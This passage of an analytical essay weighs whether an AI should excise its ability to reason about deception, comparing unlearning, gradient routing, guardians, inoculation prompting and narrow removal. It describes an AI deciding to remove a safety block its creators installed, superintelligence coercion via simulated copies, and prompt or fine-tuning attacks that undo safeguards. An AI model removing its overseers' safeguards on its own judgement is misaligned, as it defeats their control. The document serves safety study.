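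Bob has no reason to fill the gap in Alice's knowledge, though he doesn't trick her into anything. A mind that relied on others to tell it what it was missing would have the same problem whenever they gained from its ignorance.

However, gaps may close by themselves. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) points out that players can discover new moves by playing, and that some games with unawareness therefore have no stable pattern of play until the players' views of the game change. An excised mind might similarly start to rediscover cheating from its losses. To keep the advantage, an opponent would have to cheat less often or make each loss look like bad luck, such as a failed delivery that Alice would probably blame on traffic.

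Fear of teaching an opponent to betray can even lead a player to cooperate. Feinberg considers a ten-round game in which players get 2 each per round if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other loses 1. Under the usual analysis, players who fully understand the game betray each other from the start. But suppose both understand it, and each wrongly believes that the other has never thought of betrayal and would learn of it by seeing it once. Each then does best by cooperating for nine rounds and betraying in the last. Each expects a total of 21 but gets 18, because the other also betrays in the last round.

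If one player has excised betrayal and can't relearn it, the other can betray it without teaching it to betray back. The second player can do this in all ten rounds and collect 30 while the first loses 10. A real mind without betrayal might be able to walk away or complain to others, which this game doesn't allow. It would need some such response because it could no longer threaten to betray in return.

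### When ignorance protects

People are easier to cheat when they don't understand the trick, but a threat works only if its target understands it. The economist Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that being unable to understand can therefore be an advantage. A parent's threat to give a crying child "something to cry about" fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. Soldiers who don't speak the local language may be better at putting down an uprising, partly because the crowd can't intimidate them. Schelling also suggests that people can develop this kind of inability, deliberately or by instinct.

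The advantage of not understanding a threat depends on whether the adversary knows about the gap. Suppose a blackmailer demands 5 from a mind and commits to doing 20 worth of damage if it doesn't pay. A mind that understands the threat pays and loses 5. If the mind can't understand the threat and the blackmailer knows this, the blackmailer has no reason to make it, and the mind loses nothing. A blackmailer who doesn't know makes the threat, isn't paid and does the damage. If $k$ is the chance that the blackmailer knows about the gap, the expected loss for a mind that can't understand the threat is $20(1-k)$, which is less than 5 only if $k$ is above 0.75.

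In Schelling's example, soldiers facing a riot should catch nobody's eye and show no reaction to jeers, so that the crowd can see that its messages aren't getting through. A mind with a domain of reasoning removed would likewise have to make the gap known. Schelling doubts that anyone can convincingly promise to forget something, but removal might make such a promise possible if others could check that the knowledge was gone. However, announcing the gap could attract swindlers as well as discourage blackmailers. A mind that removed only its understanding of threats might avoid this if it could still understand fraud.

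Yudkowsky argues for ignorance as a defence against influences that work through a mind's own reasoning. He has suggested that an early AI with limited goals should not think about distant superintelligences, which are hypothetical AIs that alien civilisations might have built and that would be far more capable than people. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists several dangers. The AI might simulate a hostile mind so well that the simulated mind escapes its control. It might also give in to blackmail without receiving any threat, if it works out that such a mind would do something terrible unless the AI changed its goals.

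Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others edited, describes a subtler danger. Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers want and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A superintelligence could simulate a million copies of this AI, all with the same experiences as the original. If the original thinks it is equally likely to be any one of them or itself, it will put the odds at a million to one in favour of being in a simulation. It will then conclude that its "programmers" are whatever the superintelligence has made them, and may start serving the superintelligence's aims.

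The harm in this attack comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence, so no message has to reach the AI, and an AI that can't form such a model is safe. The AI must also expect the superintelligence to care about events here and to reason about how its own choices relate to the AI's predictions of them.

One commenter on the page says that an AI convinced it is in a simulation should drop that belief after being wrong a hundred times. A reply points out that the belief might be correct if the superintelligence really runs the copies.

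Nobody has observed a distant superintelligence, so the danger from one is much more speculative than the danger of fraud. But preventing an AI from thinking about such minds would also make it less useful in fewer situations than preventing it from reasoning about deception. According to Arbital, no known task would require a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, while a mind that trades, negotiates or gives advice will meet deception regularly. Removing a subject is most attractive when it can harm the mind only through the mind's own thoughts and the mind has little other use for it. Deception meets neither condition well, although losing the ability to reason about it might make the mind harder to tempt.

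### Whether a capable mind would keep the exclusion

This protection lasts only as long as the mind leaves the exclusion in place. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, an essay criticising Yudkowsky's suggestion, argues that a capable AI would remove it. In its scenario, a well-meaning AI is checking that the people it serves really are its human creators when it notices a strange block on thinking about distant superintelligences. Its creators probably installed the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence posing as them might have installed the same block to avoid discovery. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

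The essay calls such exclusions "metastable", implying that they may hold for a while but some disturbance will eventually break them. Its author would rather make the AI resistant to manipulation, but has no idea how, and admits to generalising from a single scenario.

One could reply that the AI in the scenario never lost the subject. It can still imagine a hostile superintelligence, since it suspects that one has tampered with it, so the block makes it avoid the idea without removing it. An AI that had lost the idea couldn't form that suspicion, though it might rebuild the idea. The essay's AI starts thinking about its situation after reading *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge about hackers hunting a bandit who may not be on Earth. A commenter on Arbital's page about coercion thinks it is futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering a scenario that humans can imagine.

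The mind may also have a good reason to leave the gap alone. If it chose the removal and kept a record of why, the gap has an innocent explanation. Somebody could have forged the record, but suspecting that requires reasoning about deception. A mind that had given up such reasoning might believe the record, which would make the removal unusually stable. But it might also believe a forged record with instructions to remove something else.

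A metastable exclusion may also be good enough for a limited purpose. If an AI does one task and then shuts down, the exclusion only has to last until the task is done.

Another commenter, on Arbital's page about modelling superintelligences, doubts that the problem deserves special treatment. The commenter argues that an AI with enough computing power to model a superintelligence will already be thinking about how to think, so its designers will have to make it a good judge of its own robustness anyway. A reply points out that an AI whose preferences keep it from using most of its intelligence could contain a smaller hostile mind without that restraint. This is a reason to want the exclusion, but it doesn't make the exclusion easier to maintain.

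The objection is therefore strongest against a block that someone else has installed in a capable mind with plenty to read. It is weaker if the mind chose the removal and the removal was deep enough to leave no obvious block.

### Whether a mind can audit its own gap

A mind that leaves a domain of reasoning removed will still want to know what it has lost. But in Schipper's model, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, or $KU(E)=\varnothing$. Suppose a mind knows that it is unaware of forgery. Whatever it knows is true, so it must be unaware of forgery. But to know anything about forgery, including this, it must be aware of forgery, which contradicts its being unaware.

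This result applies only to complete unawareness, and removing a domain may leave fragments of it. For example, the mind could find the word "forgery" in a note it had left itself and understand it about as well as most people understand "quark". It would then know it had a gap and have a name for it, but could not tell which of its dealings the gap affected.

A mind can use its results to detect some of the harm. In the trade example, it can count the trades that end in a loss of 10 without knowing why they do. If a quarter of all its trades end that way, it should start checking. This works because the losses are obvious. The mind may not notice when it merely gets a worse price than it could have had.

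Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared stronger and weaker agents, though none had a domain of reasoning removed. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold real goods for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In a parallel experiment kept secret from the participants, some were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, and others by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with the stronger model got objectively better results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with the weaker model did not realise they were losing out.

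Anthropic could see the difference because it could compare the two groups. A mind with a domain of reasoning removed would similarly need to compare its results with those of an unedited mind, or ask an outsider who still had the missing capacity. If it could no longer reason about deception, it would struggle to judge whether that outsider was honest.

Even a mind that knew how removing a domain of reasoning had harmed it would find it hard to judge whether to restore that domain. It could no longer imagine the temptations it had wanted to avoid, so it might see the harm clearly but hardly notice the benefits. It also couldn't use its present opinion to predict what it would think after the restoration. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of someone who goes shopping because she hasn't thought of a certain reason to save. If she thought of it, she might buy bonds or stocks, depending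 on her other beliefs. Her present choice to go shopping is not a compromise between those two. Halpern and Rêgo likewise treat a player before and after discovering a new move as two different agents.

Unlike their players, who can't prepare for a discovery they don't expect, a mind planning an excision can prepare, because it still understands what it is about to lose and why. It could write a rule to restore the domain if more than a tenth of its trades ended in a loss of 10. An opponent who wanted the gap to stay open could then cheat in no more than a tenth of trades, which would leave the mind with at least 2.6 per trade, as much as the aware mind gets from the same opponent. But someone who wanted the mind to regain its ability to deceive could stage enough losses to trigger the rule. The rule also works only if the mind can undo the removal, and the partners it hoped to reassure would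 prefer that it couldn't.

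## Keeping the defence while giving up the use

A mind that plans to restore a removed domain after heavy losses still has to suffer those losses first. It would do better to stop using deception but keep some way of recognising it in others. It could lock away its ability to reason about deception, leave that ability with somebody else, look up what it needs when necessary, keep the ability but firmly commit to not using it, or remove only the practical know-how. The example of the dealer with the forged papers can be used to test all five options.

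### Locking the capacity away

Suppose that all of the mind's reasoning about deception sat in one part of it. The mind could disconnect that part and reconnect it only under set conditions, such as a purchase above a certain price. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a part, because text on any subject changes weights throughout a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which texts can change which weights. In simplified form, the update to a weight $w_i$ after reading a text $x$ becomes

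$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, and the mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still reads every text, so the mask affects only the learning.

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject by adding spare neurons, steering the updates from text on that subject into them, and deleting them after training. Not all of the text on the subject has to be labelled. In one test, they routed only the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this effect absorption. It helps when some dangerous text has no label, but it also suggests that neurons reserved for lying could absorb knowledge of tact and surprise parties.

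Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each block of layers for biology, namely one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. The training handled articles in three ways:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made predictions, but only the reserved weights changed.
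- On a sample of articles labelled as something else, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- On the remaining articles, training went on as usual.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero. The table compares the result with two data filters. The weak filter dropped articles on biology, and the strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each figure is the share of its training that an ordinary model could skip and still match the edited one, so a high figure means a large loss of knowledge.

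| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, and it harmed knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did but more than the weak one. The filtered models improved on general subjects because the training saved by filtering went to those subjects instead. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps after either masking or strict filtering, but only 50 after the unlearning method RMU.

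But locked knowledge is useful for defence only if it is good enough when the mind unlocks it. With the reserved weights still in place, the model had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model has after 15 percent of its training. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change some of the shared weights too, that rose to 70 percent, but the model then kept the equivalent of 12 percent after deletion, instead of 1 percent. On these early results, a mind would have to choose between separating the knowledge cleanly and having enough of it for a competent defence.

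Later methods ease this conflict. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a switchable module for each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run produced a model that closely matched five separately filtered ones, and users could switch on its modules in any combination. The method also handled missing labels better than filtering did. With half the labels missing, the model without its modules reached the level that an ordinary model reaches after 60 percent of its training on the forbidden subjects, compared with 85 percent for a filtered model. The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion weights, but they did not test how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation.

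A mind that has already learned to deceive can't restart its training, so it needs a method that works on finished models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present one for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They find the experts that are more active on hazardous text than on general text, and copy eight of them in every layer. They then train the model further on both kinds of text, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text. The router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developer then removes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains.

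In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 32.4 percent without the copied experts and 80.8 percent once the researchers put them back. General scores for the two versions differed by only 2.9 points. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the version without the experts scored 42.8 percent, while a model that had only gone through RMU was back at 78.3 percent. The relocation was incomplete, though, since the model without the copies still scored 62.9 percent before the clean-up.

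Knowledge of related subjects still declined. In another model, Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues compared the full procedure with the same clean-up alone. Accuracy on ten biology and health subjects was 68.2 percent after the full procedure and 85.8 percent after the clean-up alone, although the two versions scored within a point of each other on everything else. The clean-up alone preserved the related knowledge, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. The full procedure lasted better but removed more related knowledge, as we would expect if the subjects share knowledge.

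All of these methods divide knowledge by subject, so a module for computer security contains knowledge of both defence and attack. Roland and colleagues concede that a clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

Several locks can also interfere with one another. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues for restrictions that a developer can reverse and adjust for each user. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, combined such restrictions in two models with 1.7 billion weights each, and found that restrictions that were harmless on their own could together damage fluency and performance in other subjects. Suppose a model favours the right answer to a question by a margin of 1.0, and each of two restrictions cuts that margin by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction, but both together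 reduce the margin to −0.2 and it answers wrongly. Similarly, a mind that locked away lying, threats and flattery one at a time could find each change harmless and still end up unable to negotiate.

When the locked part is open, the mind has all three grades of recognition. It can notice the dealer's fraud, work out which kind it is and predict the fake expert. When the part is closed, something outside it has to decide when to open it. In Jin and colleagues' models, the router did this well for biology, giving the new experts 65 to 76 percent of its weight on hazardous text and at most about 20 percent on general text. For computer security, it gave them only 35 to 47 percent on hazardous text. Deception would probably be harder still, because its words are ordinary. A fixed price limit requires no recognition, but a dealer who learns the limit will ask for just under it.

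With a lock, the temptation to use the capability returns whenever the lock is open, and the risk of theft is always present. Roland and colleagues could restore a capability gradually by turning up a module's contribution from zero to one, and anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Vanagas and colleagues promise protection only against people who can query the model but not change it. The mind could store the module elsewhere to guard against theft, but it would then depend on whoever keeps the module.

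### Relying on a guardian

The mind could give up deception completely and send doubtful deals to another mind that still understands deception. Li and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which vetted professionals get the unedited model. Intentions are much harder to verify than identities, and Li and colleagues note that the provider would have to verify both for its customers, as banks do.

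Developers now run programmes of this kind for computer security, but they loosen the safeguards on a capable model instead of keeping a second model that has the knowledge the first lacks. Anthropic lets every user review code, find flaws in their own software and sort security alerts, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. Professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for fewer interruptions. Anthropic says the programme now has three tiers. Organisations on its developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while subscribers to several smaller plans can apply only for the Defense Access tier. In what appears to be an earlier description, Anthropic says the programme is free but members must let the company retain their data.

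In a September email to a user, Anthropic (2026) said that it blocks ransomware development even for approved users, and that approved users who are blocked by mistake can send in the details for review.

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people who do more to prove they are defenders. Firms can request access for a whole team. The terms on OpenAI's application form make a firm's answers and assurances part of its contract.

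There is little public evidence on how well these programmes work. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher about three hours later. SecurityBrief quotes an executive at ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, as saying that verified access lets its teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would. We can't tell from a single case and a participating company's opinion how many attacks the programmes help to stop, or how many attackers get through the checks.

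Three hours is quick for paperwork, but an intruder working at the average pace of the agent that broke into Hugging Face would take nearly 500 actions in that time. Defenders therefore have to apply before they need help. Likewise, the mind should choose its guardian before it meets the dealer.

Even an approved guardian may be away when the dealer makes an offer. In the trade example from the previous section, buying unchecked brings an average of $4-14p$, where $p$ is the share of cheats. If the mind can refuse and get 0, buying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.29. But a dealer who knows that the guardian is away will choose that moment to cheat, so refusing is the safer rule. Under this rule, the mind loses 4 for every honest trade it misses, and a rival who wants to stop it from trading has a reason to keep the guardian busy.

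A corrupt guardian is worse, because the mind can no longer judge whether the guardian is lying. The mind could ask two guardians and buy only if both approve. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, both are corrupt 1 percent of the time. They may not be independent, since they could run on the same model or take money from the same dealer. The mind could also insist that the guardian pay for any fraud it misses. That gives the guardian a reason to be honest without requiring the mind to understand fraud, though someone honest would still have to settle the claims.

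A good guardian supplies all three grades of recognition, but only for the deals that the mind refers to it. If the mind refers every deal, it doesn't need to notice anything suspicious, but it pays a fee each time. This arrangement also reassures the mind's partners more than a lock does, provided the guardian never gives the mind a plan it could use. However, the guardian keeps the capacity, and may misuse it or help someone who has talked their way onto the approved list.

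### Looking the knowledge up

A mind without a guardian could keep a handbook on fraud and consult it when a deal looks odd. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage they were given, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with selective gradient masking.

The handbook would mainly help the mind with the second grade of recognition. If it describes forged papers and genuine papers attached to a copy, the mind can compare the dealer's story with both. The handbook would help less with prediction, because the dealer may have read it too, and because the mind has to notice something odd before consulting it, unless it does so for every purchase.

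There are two ways to exploit such a mind. Someone who wants it to deceive a customer could give it a manual on deception, and it might follow the manual while the text was in view. Or the dealer could give it a false handbook in which a stain on the paper is proof of age. O'Brien and colleagues supplied genuine research abstracts, so their test didn't measure how well a filtered model would resist a false one. A mind that had given up reasoning about deception seems especially likely to believe a false text.

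The mind can protect itself from forged handbooks by choosing one before the removal and keeping its hash. It can later check that the text is unaltered without having to reason about why anyone would alter it. But a fixed handbook goes out of date, and the mind would have to decide whom to trust for each new edition. A useful handbook is also a partial manual for fraud, so a mind that feared temptation would be keeping a source of it within reach.

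### Learning the domain with a stance against using it

The mind could learn everything about deception along with a firm disposition not to practise it, instead of losing the capacity. Some training results suggest that a model can understand a behaviour without engaging in it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' models became better at recognising insults without using them, and Tang and Khanna's models stopped deceiving under pressure but still detected the pressure.

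Inoculation prompting is a more general method. Suppose a developer has training examples that teach something useful along with a bad habit. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad habit, and later uses the model without that instruction. Because the model can produce the habit in training by following the instruction, training is less likely to make the habit part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

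*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) describes a small experiment in separating two harmless traits. It used 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for testing. The training answers were both playful and brief, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training, but picked up almost none of the brevity. With some other combinations of traits, training with the instruction pushed the model away from the requested trait.

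Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the method to something closer to deception. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the instructions during this training, and the resulting model very rarely misbehaved with ordinary instructions. But it had still learned the bad behaviour, which the instruction "You are evil" brought back fairly easily. Even "You write secure code" brought back some of it.

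To predict the dealer's next move, the mind may have to imagine being a forger, and a request to do that closely resembles the kind of instruction that brings the bad behaviour back. The stance would have to hold during this exercise, which is what makes the knowledge useful.

A mind that already dislikes deception may also be harder to inoculate. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a follow-up study, found that inoculation instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. This matters because earlier work found that inoculation works better when the instruction strongly produces the trait. The best of ten rephrasings of the instruction asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

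With the dealer, this mind keeps all three grades of recognition at all times, without waiting for a lock or a guardian. But everything depends on its stance, which someone who steals the mind can train away. Its partners can judge it only by its past behaviour.

### Removing only the operational part

A narrower removal would take out only the knowledge needed to commit a fraud, such as how to age paper or copy an archive's stamp. The mind would still know that documents can be false and why people falsify them.

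Li and colleagues designed the WMDP benchmark around a similar division, with three levels of knowledge. The safe level contains facts, for example that ransomware is a type of malware. The dangerous level contains working instructions, such as how to attack a power grid. The middle level contains expert knowledge that an attacker would need first, such as how to take a program apart to see how it works. Publishing the dangerous instructions to test for them would be dangerous, so the benchmark covers the middle level, and unlearning removes that knowledge.

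This approach does reach the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and after unlearning, the model did about as badly on these as on the public ones. But defenders also work at the middle level. Hugging Face's team had to reproduce the attacker's scrambling key before it could read most of the stolen secrets. Separating hazardous from ordinary knowledge is also hard. RMU damaged ordinary virology as well, while Ronchetti's method left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

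In the painting example, the mind could still suspect the papers and distinguish a forgery from a copy. It could foresee that the dealer will suggest a friendly expert, because that follows from what the dealer wants. It would be worse at predicting which details of the papers a forger would get wrong. Keeping general knowledge of fraud also brings back the risk that the mind will rebuild the missing instructions, since it would know what they have to achieve.

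How well this works depends on how much of the domain is technique. Forging a seventeenth-century receipt takes materials and practice that few people could work out for themselves, while falsely telling a customer that the gallery has closed takes almost no technique. Ordinary lying involves so little technique that removing it would leave the mind nearly as able to deceive as before.

### The arrangements compared

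The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended, and includes plain excision for comparison.

| Arrangement | Notices the fraud | Tells kinds apart | Predicts the next step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked part | Only if something outside the lock opens it | When open | When open | Theft, and temptation while open |
| Guardian | For deals it sees | For deals it sees | For deals it sees | An absent, slow or corrupt guardian |
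| Looking it up | Weakly | For kinds in the handbook | Little | False or harmful text from an attacker |
| Stance against use | Yes | Yes | Yes | A prompt, pressure or retraining that breaks the stance |
| Narrow removal | Yes | Mostly | In outline | Rebuilding what is missing |
| Plain excision | By fixed rules only | Familiar kinds only | No | Fraud in new forms |

The arrangements that preserve the most ability to recognise the removed reasoning also leave the most capacity for somebody to misuse. The guardian comes closest to avoiding this problem because it holds the capacity outside the mind, but somebody could still misuse the guardian's capacity.

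### When plain excision is the better choice

The case for plain excision is strongest when other people will control the mind. A company that releases a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who has them can decide to remove a stance or a lock inside them. Jin and colleagues intended the version without the hazardous experts for the public. No agreement with users would have changed what their full model could do after fine-tuning, when it answered 81.7 percent of the hazardous biology questions.

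Removing knowledge also defends against attackers who can only write prompts, because getting past a refusal is useless if the model doesn't have the answer. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would trick a model into answering a dangerous question. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one question each from biology and computer security, and fine-tuning is a stronger attack than any prompt.

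The same applies to coercion. An owner who orders the mind to defraud a customer can punish it, retrain it or lie about the reason. A mind with a stance against deception may or may not hold out, but one that can't plan a fraud would do the job badly even if it gave in. An owner who knew this would have less reason to try.

Keeping the capacity in fewer copies can also lower the risk of theft. Suppose each of 100 copies of a mind independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. If they all keep the capacity, the chance that a thief gets it from at least one is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. If they all give it up and rely on one guardian with the same 1 percent risk, the chance falls to 1 percent. Thieves would concentrate on the guardian, but its owner could also spend far more on protecting it than on any one copy.

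How much defence a mind loses through excision depends on how often it would have used the capacity to protect itself. A model that helps students with chemistry homework hardly ever has to recognise a plan for a nerve agent to protect itself, and people who do have to recognise one can use another model. Excision removes a serious danger from the homework model and weakens its defence only a little, although it may still harm its knowledge of related chemistry. A mind that buys paintings deals with liars in its work, so it has more use for knowledge of deception. It could choose excision if it sent every purchase to a guardian and refused to buy when the guardian was away. Without a guardian it had good reason to trust, it would probably be safer keeping the knowledge and relying on its stance.
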